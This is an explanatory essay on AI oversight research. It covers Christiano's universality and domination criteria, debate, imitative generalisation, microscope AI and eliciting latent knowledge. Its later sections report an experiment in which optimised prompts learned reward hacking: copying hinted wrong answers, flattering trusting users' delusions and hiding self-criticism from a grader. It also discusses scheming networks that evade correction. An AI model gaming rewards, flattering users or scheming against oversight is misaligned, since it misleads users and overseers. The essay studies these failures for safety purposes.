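- An observer can ask how C's output depends on the facts. Suppose a program outputs 1 when given the number 113,327, and would have output 0 if that number were not prime. Then the program in some sense knows that 113,327 is prime.
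- An observer can ascribe beliefs to one part of C, or to C under particular conditions. A system that answers differently in English and Spanish could have two sets of beliefs.

These methods can disagree, and Christiano doesn't try to choose between them, so the overseer has to be better informed than C under every reasonable method. Roughly, a method is reasonable if it doesn't itself work out the knowledge it attributes to C. For instance, a program that prints "yes" in response to every question will print "yes" when asked whether Fermat's Last Theorem is true. A method that credited the program with knowing the theorem would be unreasonable, because the observer would have to supply all the mathematics.

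### When one set of beliefs dominates another

No overseer could be more accurate than the model about everything, so that is too strict a standard for calling an overseer better informed. Even someone who learns a true fact and reasons perfectly from it will end up further from the truth on some questions, and a worse forecaster sometimes guesses right.

Christiano therefore asks whom an observer would trust. One set of beliefs, E1, dominates another, E2, if the following holds for every X and every Φ:

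E[X | Φ(E1, E2)] = E[E1[X] | Φ(E1, E2)]

The symbols have these meanings:

- X is any quantity with an upper and a lower limit. It might be 1 if it rains tomorrow and 0 if it doesn't.
- E1 and E2 are the two sets of beliefs under comparison. Each is in effect an endless table with an estimate for every quantity, and E1[X] is the first table's estimate of X.
- E is the observer's own expectation.
- Φ(E1, E2) is any piece of information about the two tables that the observer might receive. It has to be simple to state and, roughly, to concern a finite number of entries, each only to within some margin.
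- The vertical bar means "given".

The left side is the observer's best estimate of X after receiving the information. The right side is what the observer then expects the first table's estimate to be. If the two are always equal, the observer adopts the first table's estimates.

Suppose one forecaster puts the chance of rain at 0.8 and another puts it at 0.3, and the observer hears both numbers. The right side is 0.8. For the first forecaster to dominate, the left side must also be 0.8, so the observer has to adopt the first forecaster's number and disregard both the second forecaster's and their own earlier opinion. An observer who would settle on 0.55, or even 0.75, thinks the second forecaster knows something the first has missed. The rule must also hold for other information, such as that the forecasters differ by more than 0.4.

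Whether the condition holds depends on who the observer is. Christiano would trust a debate that he judged himself, but he would trust one judged by someone else only if he believed that person knew everything he knew. So a company's engineers might conclude that their AI serves its users well, while users with different beliefs disagree. He thought this was no worse than the situation with any other product.

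The observer's trust also depends on how a system reached its answers. Two programs might give the same estimates, one after a long calculation and the other because a programmer typed in a lucky guess. The observer could reasonably trust only the first.

One objection to asking only that people believe the overseer is better informed is that people too ignorant to see a danger will trust an overseer that misses it. Christiano replies that work on safety began because people expected something to go wrong, so a method that removes the grounds for that expectation has dealt with the original problem. The condition is also stricter than it looks, because people must still trust the overseer after learning anything about what the two systems believe. If C proposes a computer design with a hidden flaw, and C's beliefs imply that an attack using it would work, the overseer must know about the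 flaw. C might still win by luck, by making an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be right. A search through enough computations would find a lucky one, so Christiano would apply the condition to the whole search and not only to the computation it selects.

### An overseer for each computation

No single overseer can dominate every computation, since there is always a larger computation with more sophisticated beliefs. Christiano therefore defines a family of overseers, with one overseer A[C] for each computation C. The family is universal if A[C] dominates C for every C, under every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to C. He wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. For example, HCH with a budget of kn might dominate anything HCH could do with a budget of n, for some fixed k. If k were 10, the overseer would use ten times as much compute as the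 model. That would still be practical if the overseer had to score far fewer than a tenth of the model's actions.

In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is, and it searches perfectly whenever it has to search. One candidate is a debate between flawless debaters, with more rounds for more complex computations. In the practical version, the search is imperfect, but the overseer can use C as a hint. If C is the training of a neural network, the debaters might share its weights and consult individual examples from its data. Christiano didn't think any of his practical candidates was likely to be universal without some further mechanism.

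Christiano thought even the idealised candidates would fail if there were no limits on the messages people inside them could receive, because some messages would make a person behave badly. He would limit what each person sees to a range in which they remain reasonable. But a person who sees only short messages can't use everything they know, and an observer who knows more will not fully trust the result. Christiano could evaluate the system from the viewpoint of a less informed observer, but then somebody has to decide whether that viewpoint is good enough. When a reader pressed him on this, he compared it to learning that someone who knew little chemistry would expect an AI to do well. The AI might still cause a chemical accident that a chemist would have foreseen, but he thought the news should be reassuring on the whole.

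Universality would also help with the persuasive but false messages that a critic expected to spread through a huge tree of copies. Christiano proposed filtering answers with a second HCH, which would look for the best argument that something in the tree's work has gone wrong and then decide whether to discard the answer. A universal filter would know whatever a message "knows" about why it will fool people. Three filters would vote, and if each failed independently with a probability of one in a thousand, at least two would fail together about three times in a million. The weak point is the assumption of independence, because a message that fools one filter may well fool all three.

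### Four computations to understand

Christiano tested the idea on four kinds of computation. In the first three, C searches through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a large set of past questions, then runs f on new questions. Training a neural network is a search of this kind. The overseer can see the past questions and their answers.

**Deduction.** Here f reasons from general rules, such as the rules of poker or the rule that Bob's eyes are more likely to twitch when he is lying. Christiano expects HCH to manage this case. It can follow f's reasoning step by step and see that the past answers are just what the rules would lead one to expect. By Bayes' theorem, the probability of the rules given the answers is proportional to

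P(answers | rules) × P(rules)

so a good record makes the rules more believable. Once HCH accepts the rules, it can draw the same conclusions from them as f does.

**Physical modelling.** Here f answers questions by simulating a physical situation. HCH can run the same simulation and learn from its track record that the physics is accurate. But suppose f simulates, atom by atom, a room with Alice and Bob in it. The simulation contains a lot of information about them, all in terms of atoms. HCH has to find a translation from atoms to facts about Alice and Bob, which Christiano calls a bridging hypothesis. It can search for translations that fit what it already knows about them. He hoped this search would not be much harder than the search that found the physics, because physics that answers questions about people must already contain part of the translation.

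**Alien reasoning.** In the third case, f predicts whether the stock market will rise today, using a method no person would think of. It fills in a square table of numbers. Row i and column i both stand for the same yes-or-no fact about the world, though f contains no labels. The entry in row i and column j serves as the probability that facts i and j are both true, which limits what the entries can be. If fact i is certain, for example, the probability of i and j together must equal the probability of j alone. Of all the tables within these limits, f uses the one with the largest determinant, a single number calculated from all the entries. Its forecast is the entry in the top left corner.

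HCH can easily learn that the corner of the table is a good forecast. But the rest of the table may also contain accurate beliefs, such as that a particular bank is about to fail, and a universal overseer has to know those too. To learn them, it must guess what each row represents and then decide whether to believe the entries.

Christiano thought a good enough reasoner could do this by comparing two explanations. The first is that, under a certain labelling of the rows, f matches known facts in its limits and also forecasts well, both by coincidence. The second is that, under that labelling, the real world tends to look like the tables with large determinants. The second explanation accounts for both the limits and the good forecasts with a single claim, so the reasoner should find it more probable and then believe the other entries as well. Christiano called this discussion "pretty speculative".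 A mathematical argument explains why such tables tend to be accurate, but he didn't want the overseer to depend on finding it, because many methods that work in practice may have no such argument.

**A process that designs its successor.** In the last case, C contains a process f that designs a new way of reasoning, g, and C uses g with little testing. The overseer can't learn to trust g from its record of success, because g doesn't have one. But people trust g only because they trust f and f has reasons to think g will work. An overseer that dominates f knows those reasons. It can then approach g as a new problem, using everything f knew as well as its own earlier knowledge.

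Christiano was tentatively optimistic about this last case, perhaps surprisingly, since AI that designs better AI alarms many people. He was much more worried about opaque computations that "just work", like those in the modelling and alien cases. Neural networks look more like these computations than like a chain of deductions. His treatment of all three cases with a past record also assumes that HCH can weigh hypotheses as an ideal statistician would. This is a strong assumption, because HCH consists of people who pass one another short messages.

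### Ramanujan's intuitions

*Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as a human example of opaque reasoning. He once heard a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500. The task is to find the house for which the numbers to its left and the numbers to its right have the same sum. The answer is house 204 on a street of 288. Ramanujan replied with a continued fraction that gave every solution for streets of any length, and said that it had simply come to his mind. Later mathematicians could check most of his results. The essay suggests that people who break their reasoning into explicit steps might be able to check such results but still have no way of producing the intuitions behind them.

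A reader guessed that HCH would have to work out how a Ramanujan-like program functioned and then reason the same way. The reader thought this possible, but saw no reason why the computation required should stay within a fixed multiple of the program's own. Understanding a convoluted program might require new theories, and the computation required could grow much faster than the size of the program.

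Christiano's view was that an overseer may use an intuition "because it works". It has to do more only if the same intuition also implies things that nobody can check against the record. For those there are two hypotheses to compare. One is that the process outputs true statements. The other is that it outputs true statements whenever the overseer can check them. Both fit a perfect record equally well, so the record can't change the odds between them:

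P(first | record) / P(second | record) = P(first) / P(second)

One reader worried that the second hypothesis could keep a probability of almost a half, which would be dangerous in a scheme that relied on such judgments repeatedly. Christiano replied that a process of the second kind is probably catastrophic only if it is working to push the system off course. To rule that out, the overseer has to know what the process is doing internally. But this is the same problem as with the warehouse network, which behaves well until nobody can correct it, and the definition was supposed to explain how an overseer could detect that.

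### Objections to the definition

The equation has an awkward consequence. If the observer has just thought of a random number, the overseer must know it, since otherwise the observer wouldn't adopt the overseer's estimate of it. A reader suggested asking for less. The observer could interpret the overseer's estimate in any way, as long as further information about the two systems didn't change the conclusion:

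E[X | E1[X]] = E[X | E1[X], Φ(E1, E2)]

Christiano answered with a counterexample. Suppose each of two boxes holds a 0 or a 1 with equal probability. Two forecasters know what is in both boxes, but only the observer knows which box counts. X is the number in that box. Say the first box holds 1, the second holds 0, and the first one counts. Forecaster 1 doesn't know which box counts and estimates X at 0.5. The observer, hearing only this estimate, can tell that the boxes differ but not which one holds the 1, and also estimates 0.5. If the observer then hears that forecaster 2 is sure the first box holds 1, the observer's estimate rises to 1. The weaker condition therefore fails, even though forecaster 2 knows nothing that forecaster 1 doesn't. Christiano regarded the dependence on an observer as a defect of his approach. He hoped for a definition based on justified belief, but noted that philosophers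 have long worked on similar problems without making the kind of progress he needed.

Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a more basic objection. Christiano's procedure infers beliefs from what a system does, and Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) had argued in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that preferences can't be inferred that way. The paper describes a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which includes all the person's biases and turns R into behaviour, π = p(R). An observer sees π and tries to recover p and R.

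Their first theorem is that for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner p gives p(R) = π. The proof takes one line, since p can be a planner that produces π whatever the person wants. So behaviour alone can't rule out anything a person might want. A chess player who keeps winning may want to win and be good at chess, or may want to lose and be so bad at pursuing that goal that they always win.

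Surprisingly, the usual remedy of preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. Any explanation has to contain enough information to reproduce π. An absurd one, such as "this person wants nothing and always does π", contains hardly anything more, while a sensible account of someone's wants and biases is longer. The player who wants to lose also takes only slightly longer to describe than the one who wants to win, because the description reverses the sign of both the planner and the reward. These results are partly informal, since the length of a program depends on the programming language. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what people are like, and that these can't come from observation.

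The theorem concerns preferences, but the same worry applies to beliefs. Someone who leaves an umbrella at home may expect a dry day and want to stay dry, or may expect rain and want to get wet. Armstrong concluded that Christiano would be prescribing beliefs to a system rather than discovering them.

The best answer is Christiano's reply to another reader, who had asked whether a program that adds two numbers has beliefs about addition. He said he wasn't assuming any fact of the matter about what a system believes. The overseer has to do at least as well as every reasonable interpretation, so nobody needs to find the right one. Absurd interpretations do no harm, because made-up beliefs contain no information and are easy to beat. For example, saying that the adding program has beliefs about which sums please God would not make the overseer's task harder. C is difficult to dominate only where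 it has done real work to make its beliefs accurate. This seems to meet most of Armstrong's objection, since his theorem is a problem for someone who has to settle on a single interpretation. The theorem also applies to an observer who sees only behaviour, whereas a practical overseer could look at the network's weights and training data.

But this answer depends entirely on the word "reasonable", which Christiano never defined and which he called the biggest source of informality in his account. In the simulated room, the positions of the atoms determine whether Bob is in pain, but working that out from the positions takes a good deal of work. If that work counts as part of the ascription, the simulation doesn't know that Bob is in pain, and the overseer needn't know it either. If the simulation does know, a universal overseer has to find out. The definition doesn't settle which facts of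 this kind it covers, though they are the ones people would most want from an overseer.

### What theorists have proved since

As of late 2026, nobody appears to have proved or refuted that HCH or debate is universal. In 2020 Hubinger left open whether HCH is universal enough for the tasks people want advanced AI to do. He added that it only needs to work with the people whose answers would actually train the model, not with an untrained person picked at random.

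Theorists have proved more about debate, but mostly about how far it can extend what a judge with limited computing power can decide, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) observes. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) sets out the basic result, which dates from 2018. One debater proposes an answer and the other attacks it, in alternating turns. The answer is correct exactly when the first debater has a strategy that gets the judge to accept, however the other replies. With enough rounds, a judge who can do only quick calculations can settle any problem in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, even if it would need an enormous amount of time.

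Two later formal analyses treat the task as a computation that occasionally requires a person's judgment. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* points out that in these proofs, the person's judgments define what is correct. The proofs therefore can't establish universality, which requires the overseer to know what the model knows even where a person's judgment would be wrong.

Lechner and colleagues also object that the existence of a winning argument doesn't mean that training will find it. In their model, the debaters don't know the judge's standards and have to learn them from one verdict at a time, without seeing the true answers. They found problems that competing debaters can never learn but that cooperating debaters learn after a fixed number of mistakes. They also found that a few wrong verdicts can cause many more mistakes. In some problems where a perfect judge would let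 the debaters learn after d mistakes, k wrong verdicts force a number of mistakes proportional to d times k. If d is 20, a judge who errs in one debate in a hundred could leave the model wrong in about one case in five, depending on the constant of proportionality. In ordinary learning from labelled examples, the same rate of wrong labels would lead to an error rate of about one in a hundred.

Last, they criticize the assumption that an AI's advantage over people lies in computing power. They think it more likely that the AI has learned facts about the world that people haven't. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, seems to solve a problem that is intractable in general. They think it probably succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that actually occur in nature. A judge who follows an argument step by step can make up for a lack of computing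 power, but it is less clear how the steps could give the judge what a model has learned from its data.

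## Knowledge that comes only from data

Christiano gives the height of the Eiffel Tower as an example of a question that amplification cannot answer. He told Filan that the question does not break down into simpler ones, so someone has to go and look at the tower or run "some crazy simulation of Earth from the dawn of time".

Suppose H asks several copies of the current model how tall the tower is, and none can answer. They can pass the question to further copies, but the whole tree contains no information about the tower. H has to guess, and distillation trains the next model to repeat the guess. H could look up one fact like this, but a network trained on much of the internet learns an enormous number of them, along with patterns that nobody has written down. The unaligned agent would have all of this knowledge.

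### Why learning does not fit into the loop

People can divide up the work of learning. A huge team could read everything the network trained on, a few pages each, and draw its own conclusions. Christiano thinks this is realistic in a sense. But besides factored cognition, amplification requires a model that can do the pieces, because copies of it answer the subquestions. The locker task met this requirement easily, since a model that can take four steps can also take two. The pieces of learning are more like "read this article and note what it implies about Paris". Gradient descent did the equivalent work when it adjusted the weights. The resulting weights encode the height of the tower, but the model may not have learned how to find it out.

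In 2020 Christiano called this kind of knowledge "inaccessible". Information is accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that gets the checkable answers right also provides it. A model that predicts what Alice will say may represent what she is thinking, but people can check only what she says. Some inaccessible knowledge, like Ramanujan's intuitions, has no supporting argument that a debater could lay out.

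Christiano compared people who do without inaccessible information to a company that makes every decision by running experiments on quantities it can easily measure. Its code would become impossible to maintain and it would lose its customers' goodwill, because it measures neither maintainability nor goodwill. He also argued that people need to know whether a plan is good for them to use AI well, whereas an AI with other goals is dangerous if it can predict progress toward any long-term goal at all.

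### Searching for a manual instead of a network

*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* describes a world where people have invented machine learning but not Newtonian mechanics. They train a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it accurately predicts the positions many days ahead, but they still know nothing about gravity. With the law of gravitation, they could make the same predictions and also work out the path of a spacecraft.

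In *Learning the prior* (2020), Christiano proposed searching directly for something like the law, which he describes as a reference manual. The method adjusts this manual until people who rely on it predict well, whereas ordinary training adjusts a network until the network itself predicts well. It later became known as imitative generalisation. Beth Barnes, who had worked on it with Christiano at OpenAI, explained it more fully in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)* (2021).

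Let D be a set of past questions x with known answers y, and let D* be a set of new questions. D might contain forecasting questions from the last few years, and D* might contain questions about the coming years that matter for planning. The usual approach is to fit a network to D and run it on D*. But many networks fit D, and which one training produces has little to do with what a sensible person would conclude from the same data.

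If D were small, the developers could hire someone to read it all and then answer the new questions. When D contains billions of examples, nobody can read it, so people need a manual, z, that contains its lessons. The method has six steps:

1. Start with a draft of z.
2. Ask people how plausible the draft is on its face. The logarithm of the probability they give is log prior(z).
3. For each question x in D, ask people to take z on faith and say how likely the known answer y is. This gives log P(y | x, z).
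4. Score the draft by adding these up: log prior(z) + Σ log P(y | x, z), where the sum runs over all the examples in D.
5. Change z to raise the score, and repeat until it stops rising. Call the result z*.
6. Give z* to people and ask them to answer a random sample of the questions in D*. Train a network to imitate their answers, and use it for the rest.

People can't rejudge every example each time the draft z changes, so networks learn to predict their judgments and keep training on new ones as z changes. People may also find it easier to say which of two drafts is more plausible than to score either one. They never have to consider more than one example at a time.

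One reader asked Christiano whether these networks might store facts about the data in their own weights, where nobody could read them. He answered that training would not reward this. The networks are trained only to predict what a person with the manual would say, so a fact about D improves their score only if it is in the manual.

It also matters that people with the manual carry the lessons of D over to D*, because an ordinary network might go wrong at that step. The imitating network only has to answer more questions from the pool its training sample came from. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter, pointed out that this is still not completely safe. Suppose the network trains on N answers and then gives 10N more, with a 1 in 10N chance of a catastrophic answer each time. It would have about a 90% chance of giving no catastrophic answers during training, and about a 63% chance of giving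 at least one afterwards.

Christiano agreed that the method guarantees good behaviour only on average, and would again rely on an adversary to find the rare failures. But an adversary is useful only if someone can recognise a bad answer, and the overseers may not know enough to do that without the manual.

### The match with Bayesian updating

Bayes' theorem gives the probability of a manual once the data is in:

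P(z | D) = prior(z) × Π P(y | x, z) / P(D)

The product runs over all the examples, which the formula treats as independent given z. P(D) is the same for every manual, so it doesn't affect which one is best. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and gives the score in step 4. The manual with the highest score is therefore the one that an ideal reasoner with people's initial beliefs would find most probable after reading all of D.

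The most probable manual might still be overconfident. Christiano therefore lets z express uncertainty, for example by saying that each person with a certain disease infects between two and three others. In that case z describes a probability distribution over hypotheses h. Barnes notes that the match with Bayesian updating is then exact, as long as a different penalty replaces log prior(z). The penalty is KL(z ‖ prior), a measure of how far z departs from what people believed beforehand, which is zero only if the two are identical. The score becomes the left side of this identity:

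E_z[log P(D | h)] − KL(z ‖ prior) = log P(D) − KL(z ‖ posterior)

The first term measures how well the hypotheses in z fit the data on average. On the right, "posterior" means the beliefs that correct updating on D would produce. Since log P(D) doesn't depend on z, the score is highest when the last term is zero, which happens when z equals the posterior.

The result assumes that people's judgments of plausibility and likelihood are consistent enough to count as probabilities. Christiano suggested making this assumption while studying whether the search is feasible, and dealing with human error later.

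### Huskies on snow and on grass

Barnes illustrates the method with photographs of dogs. The people who label them know what a dog breed is but don't know the breeds' names. In the labelled photos, every husky is standing on snow, but in the new photos some huskies are on grass. A network trained in the usual way might learn that a husky is a fluffy dog that looks like a wolf, or that any picture with many white pixels in its lower half shows a husky. Both rules fit the labelled photos equally well, and nothing about a network makes it more likely to learn the sensible one.

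The following numbers are invented. Suppose there are 100 labelled photos, and someone who follows either rule gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 on each. People consider the wolf rule a plausible meaning for "husky" and give it a prior of one in a thousand, while the pixel rule gets one in a million. A third rule, that huskies are small dogs, is vague enough to get one in a hundred, but someone who followed it would give the correct labels a probability of only 0.5 each. With natural logarithms, the scores are:

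| Rule in the manual | Log prior | Log likelihood of 100 labels | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husky is a large, fluffy dog like a wolf | −6.9 | −5.1 | −12.0 |
| A husky is a picture with white pixels below | −13.8 | −5.1 | −18.9 |
| A husky is a small dog | −4.6 | −69.3 | −73.9 |

The data rules out the small-dog rule, despite its higher prior. The other two rules fit the data equally well, so the choice between them depends on people's prior, which makes the wolf rule a thousand times more probable than the pixel rule. Someone using the manual with the wolf rule will call a wolf-like dog on grass a husky.

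Enough data can outweigh the prior. Suppose the labelled photos also included poodles on snow labelled "husky", and that this label had a probability of 0.95 under the pixel rule and 0.05 under the wolf rule. Each such photo would multiply the odds of the pixel rule over the wolf rule by 19, so three of them would put the pixel rule ahead. Imitative generalisation therefore protects against a bad rule that fits the data no better than a sensible one, but not against a bad rule that fits better.

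Barnes admits that the method isn't needed for dogs, since the labellers could read a guide or study the photos themselves. It is meant for subjects where no guide exists and the pattern is too complicated for people to find by looking. It also assumes that the networks are good enough to imitate people's judgments. If they aren't, their quirks will influence which manual is selected.

### Writing the manual in words

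The simplest manual would be a long text. Christiano originally imagined something like a library, with facts about the world, ways of making forecasts and guesses at important quantities. Nobody could read it all, so two AI models would debate what it implied about each question and quote short passages to the judge. This would also help with a weakness of the basic method, in which people with a few pages of notes would forecast worse than someone who had spent years practising on the data, and probably worse than a network fitted to it.

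Searching for a good long text is hard because gradient descent has no gradient to follow from one sentence to a better one. Christiano and Barnes both suggest that people could propose drafts or changes, and a model could learn to imitate these proposals and make many more. Christiano also considered texts of trillions of words, too long to write down, which a model would represent by producing any passage on request.

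The harder problem is that much of what networks learn is hard to put into words. Christiano told Filan about an image classifier that has learned that a certain kind of curve often belongs to a book. Someone could describe the curve, but the description would take up far more space than the weights do, and there are many such curves. Barnes thinks pictures could help people understand instructions about dogs, because people are already good at seeing, but finds it much less clear how to help someone understand instructions about how proteins fold.

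A network might also contain a simulation of atoms, specified by a billion numbers. A text with a billion numbers would be much harder to find than the network, and its readers would still face an ontology mismatch, since it would describe atoms rather than people. By 2021 Christiano thought the method was "completely screwed" if the manual had to be in text.

### Writing notes on a network

Barnes's alternative is a manual made up of a neural network and notes on what its parts do. A note might say that neuron 327 detects dog ears, or that the last neuron indicates a husky. The search adjusts the weights and the notes together. It can start from a network already trained on the labelled photos, so it doesn't have to learn to recognise fur from scratch.

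If the manual is a network rather than a text, people can use parts of it without understanding how those parts work. Barnes gives the example of a blind person labeling photos. With a text, that person would have to go through the image pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges were. With a network, they could read off that the detectors for pointed ears and a fluffy coat had fired, and conclude that the photo probably shows a husky. They could answer other questions about the dog in the same way.

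But the notes may be false. If a note calls the snow detector a husky detector, people who trust it will label all the training photos correctly, so the likelihood can't reveal the error and only the prior can. Someone who studied the network might see that snow activates the "husky" neuron while ears, tail and coat contribute nothing, and conclude that the note is wrong. This is the same choice as the one between the wolf rule and the pixel rule, but it is much harder because a person can judge the pixel rule by reading one sentence, while judging the note requires tracing connections through a network that may have billions of weights. If the network predicts protein shapes, they may not even know what a plausible connection would look like.

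Christiano came to expect that the manual would have to resemble a network. In the discussion under *Learning the prior*, he said it needed to be only about as large as the network it replaced, because the weights are already a compressed version of the data. He then admitted that a manual as good as the network might have to look "quite a lot like the weights", and that the method might just restate the original problem. This concession is serious because the method began as a way to avoid understanding a trained network, and this version requires people to understand one well enough to judge whether its notes make sense.

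### Microscope AI

In a related proposal, microscope AI, developers train a network and use interpretability tools to examine what it has learned, but never run it to make decisions. People use what they find to do the work themselves. Barnes describes this as safer because the developers deploy nothing that resembles an agent and can inspect each piece of knowledge before anyone relies on it.

In the world without Newton, the developers would look inside the planet network for the part that represented gravity and write down what they found. With imitative generalisation, they would search for the law itself, testing candidates by the predictions people made with them. Both methods require the network's knowledge to be put into a form people can use, and it isn't clear that this is always possible. OpenAI's Microscope, a collection of images showing what the neurons in several image classifiers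 respond to, was an early attempt to do this. Barnes reports that the team behind it learned a lot about telling dog breeds apart, though she thought it hard to say whether such tools could convey everything a model knows.

### Is the manual easier to find than a schemer?

Christiano hopes that knowledge takes up less space than a scheming agent, and the same hope applies to the manual. If the manual is smaller than the agent, gradient descent may find it more easily.

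A rough calculation suggests that this advantage is slim. Say the knowledge takes up K weights in a network and the scheming takes up S more, and that putting the knowledge in a form people can use multiplies its size by b. The manual is smaller than the schemer only if

bK < K + S, or equivalently b < 1 + S/K

If K were a billion and S ten million, b would have to be less than 1.01. These numbers are invented, but S is probably small compared with K, since a goal takes up much less space than knowledge of physics, medicine and law. So if readability makes the manual more than a percent or so larger, the schemer is smaller than the manual. Christiano expects readability to add a great deal to the size of text. The annotated network comes closer, but its notes also add to its size.

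The argument still has some force, because in imitative generalisation the two don't compete on size alone. A text does nothing until somebody reads it, so a search restricted to texts can't return an agent. A search over annotated networks could, and people would then have to notice the agent when they judged whether the notes fitted the network. One reader of Christiano's post pointed out that ordinary training also produces the networks that predict people's judgments, so one of those networks could be the schemer and rate a harmful manual as plausible. People can check a sample of the ratings, but Kokotajlo's calculation applies here too.

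Christiano himself thought it fairly likely that the method would need more ordinary safeguards as well, such as an adversary.

### A partial test with prompts

Language models can learn through text they are given as well as through changes to their weights. Most products give the model a system prompt, a set of instructions that it reads before the user's message, and coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex also keep notes for later use. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) trained a model entirely through its prompt to find out whether people could read what it had learned and delete the parts they didn't want.

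They used an existing method called GEPA. One language model, the executor, attempts a batch of tasks with the current prompt. A second, more capable model, the optimiser, reads the attempts and their rewards and writes a new prompt. If the new prompt gets a higher reward on the same batch, GEPA tests it on further tasks and adds it to a pool of candidates for revision. The executor's weights never change. The executor was Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with about 30 billion weights, and the optimisers were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

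The method Biddulph and Carroll use has a lot in common with imitative generalisation, though they do not present their work as a test of it. The prompt corresponds to the manual, the executor to the person who takes the manual on faith, and the optimiser to the model that proposes drafts. Unlike imitative generalisation, GEPA has no prior, since it scores a prompt only by the resulting reward.

The researchers built three environments in which the reward was deliberately flawed:

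- **Hinted questions.** The executor answers multiple-choice questions from a standard test. Half of them contain a hint at a wrong answer, such as a black square beside one option, and on those the reward goes to the wrong answer.
- **Targeted sycophancy.** Simulated users ask whether a delusional idea is true. Notes on past conversations show whether each user trusts AI uncritically. The reward favours sensible answers to sceptical users and agreement with trusting ones.
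- **Word chains.** The executor links two words through a series of common phrases, then lists reasons why each link might be invalid. The AI grader reads the list, so an honest one can lower the reward.

The researchers also measured a true reward, meant to stand for what they actually wanted. The best prompts earned high rewards by exploiting the flaws:

| Environment | Flawed reward | True reward | Exploited the flaw when possible |
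|---|---|---|---|
| Hinted questions (six kinds of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Targeted sycophancy | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word chains | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

These prompts described the exploits openly. One instructed the executor to look for the black square and choose that option regardless of the question. Another, for word chains, instructed it never to "express doubt about your own answer". Biddulph and Carroll also trained the same executor by reinforcement learning, which changes the weights. When models often exploited the flaw, an AI monitor reading the prompts found the strategy more consistently than one reading the written reasoning of the reinforcement-trained models. To check the AI judges behind these measurements, two people labelled 120 cases each. They agreed with the judges 88% of the time and with each other 93% of the time.

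The researchers then had a language model delete the instructions that described the exploit. On average the flawed reward fell, the true reward rose and exploits became less frequent. One sycophancy prompt had told the executor to sort users by trust, agree enthusiastically with the trusting ones and correct the sceptical ones kindly. The edited version told it to correct everyone kindly, explain the psychology and recommend professional help. The executor had learned how to answer sceptical users well, and deleting the bad instructions extended those answers to everyone.

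How much useful knowledge survived depended on the environment. In one example from the hinted questions, only an instruction about how to format the answer remained. In an example from word chains, the edited prompt kept advice on which words make good links. It also kept a claim that ordinary pairs such as "the car" were acceptable and would score highly, although the task requires set phrases whose meaning doesn't follow from the separate words. The researchers had told the editing model to remove a different exploit. Someone reading such a prompt without being told which exploit to look for would have to spot both.

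In Barnes's example the data couldn't separate the good rule from the bad one. In these environments the reward favours the bad rule, as the mislabelled poodles would, so a prior might not have ruled it out. The protection here comes from being able to read and change the prompt, as in microscope AI. In a version of the experiment even closer to that proposal, the researchers showed the optimiser answers from a model already trained by reinforcement learning and asked it to write instructions that would reproduce them. In word chains this raised the final reward by about 0.18, which suggests that some of what the weights had learned could be put into words.

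### What the prompts could not hold

Reinforcement learning needed roughly 20 to 160 times as many attempts by the executor as finding a prompt did, but in two of the three environments no prompt fully matched its performance. A company that cared mainly about performance would therefore still have a reason to train the weights. Biddulph and Carroll expect that developers will need to combine prompts with reinforcement learning.

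A readable prompt can have effects that aren't obvious from its wording. After the main exploit was gone from one prompt, a phrase describing the executor as "a logic engine designed to interact with a grading script" still made the executor copy hinted answers more often. In another prompt, a list of jargon such as "quantum" and "surveillance" led it to support users' delusions with pseudoscience. Biddulph and Carroll think a careful reader would notice such remnants. That is plausible for a prompt of a few hundred words, but less so for a library.

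A prompt also leaves out what the executor already does without being told. In an early version of word chains, the executor rarely criticised its own work whatever the prompt said, so the optimised prompts didn't need an instruction against it. The study used only one executor and only exploits simple enough to carry out without written reasoning. In most of the experiments, the researchers also asked the optimiser to look for exploits, because it seemed to avoid suggesting them on its own.

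For the problem of the Eiffel Tower, the experiment's main limit is that the prompts had to contain little information. The longest of the best prompts was about 3,500 characters, and shortening often removed more than half of a prompt with little loss of reward. The prompts were instructions for using knowledge the executor already had in its weights. One line in the sycophancy prompt was enough to instruct the executor to cite quantum physics, because it had already learned about the subject from its training data. Nobody had to write that knowledge down, so the experiment doesn't show that anyone could write it down.

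## Reporting beliefs or reporting what people would say

A network can also hold knowledge in a form that matches none of the concepts people use. In the conversation with Filan, Christiano described a model that represents the world only as atoms bouncing around. If someone asks it for the action that leaves the fewest atoms in a room, it can search the possible actions for it. It can't do the same for an action that leaves people happy, because nothing in its calculations represents people.

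The model can still hold a conversation about happiness. It predicts what a camera will record, including people's faces and words, so it can predict when someone watching the footage would say that people were happy. If its makers treat those predictions as answers and search for a future with happy people, they will get a future in which people appear happy on camera, whether or not they are.

An ontology mismatch is a difference between the concepts a model reasons in and the concepts people use. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano and colleagues doubt that real mismatches will be as tidy as the one in the atoms example. A model might forecast politics from principles about how ideas spread, without representing what any one person wants. They worry most about mismatches too messy to describe, and they point to language models, in which people can recognise some computations but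 not others.

Some mismatches are harmless. Suppose an AI knows that viruses cause flu, while its overseers blame bad air, which they call miasma. If ten guests fall ill with flu after a party, the AI may as well agree that there was miasma, since the overseers use the word for whatever normally makes people fall ill together. If someone poisoned the guests, the AI should say there was no miasma. Christiano and colleagues ask for honesty only on plain questions whose answers would be obvious to anyone who knew what had happened. They think this may be enough for safety, because people who can find out whether they are really alive and well can leave harder questions to their future selves.

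### The guarded diamond

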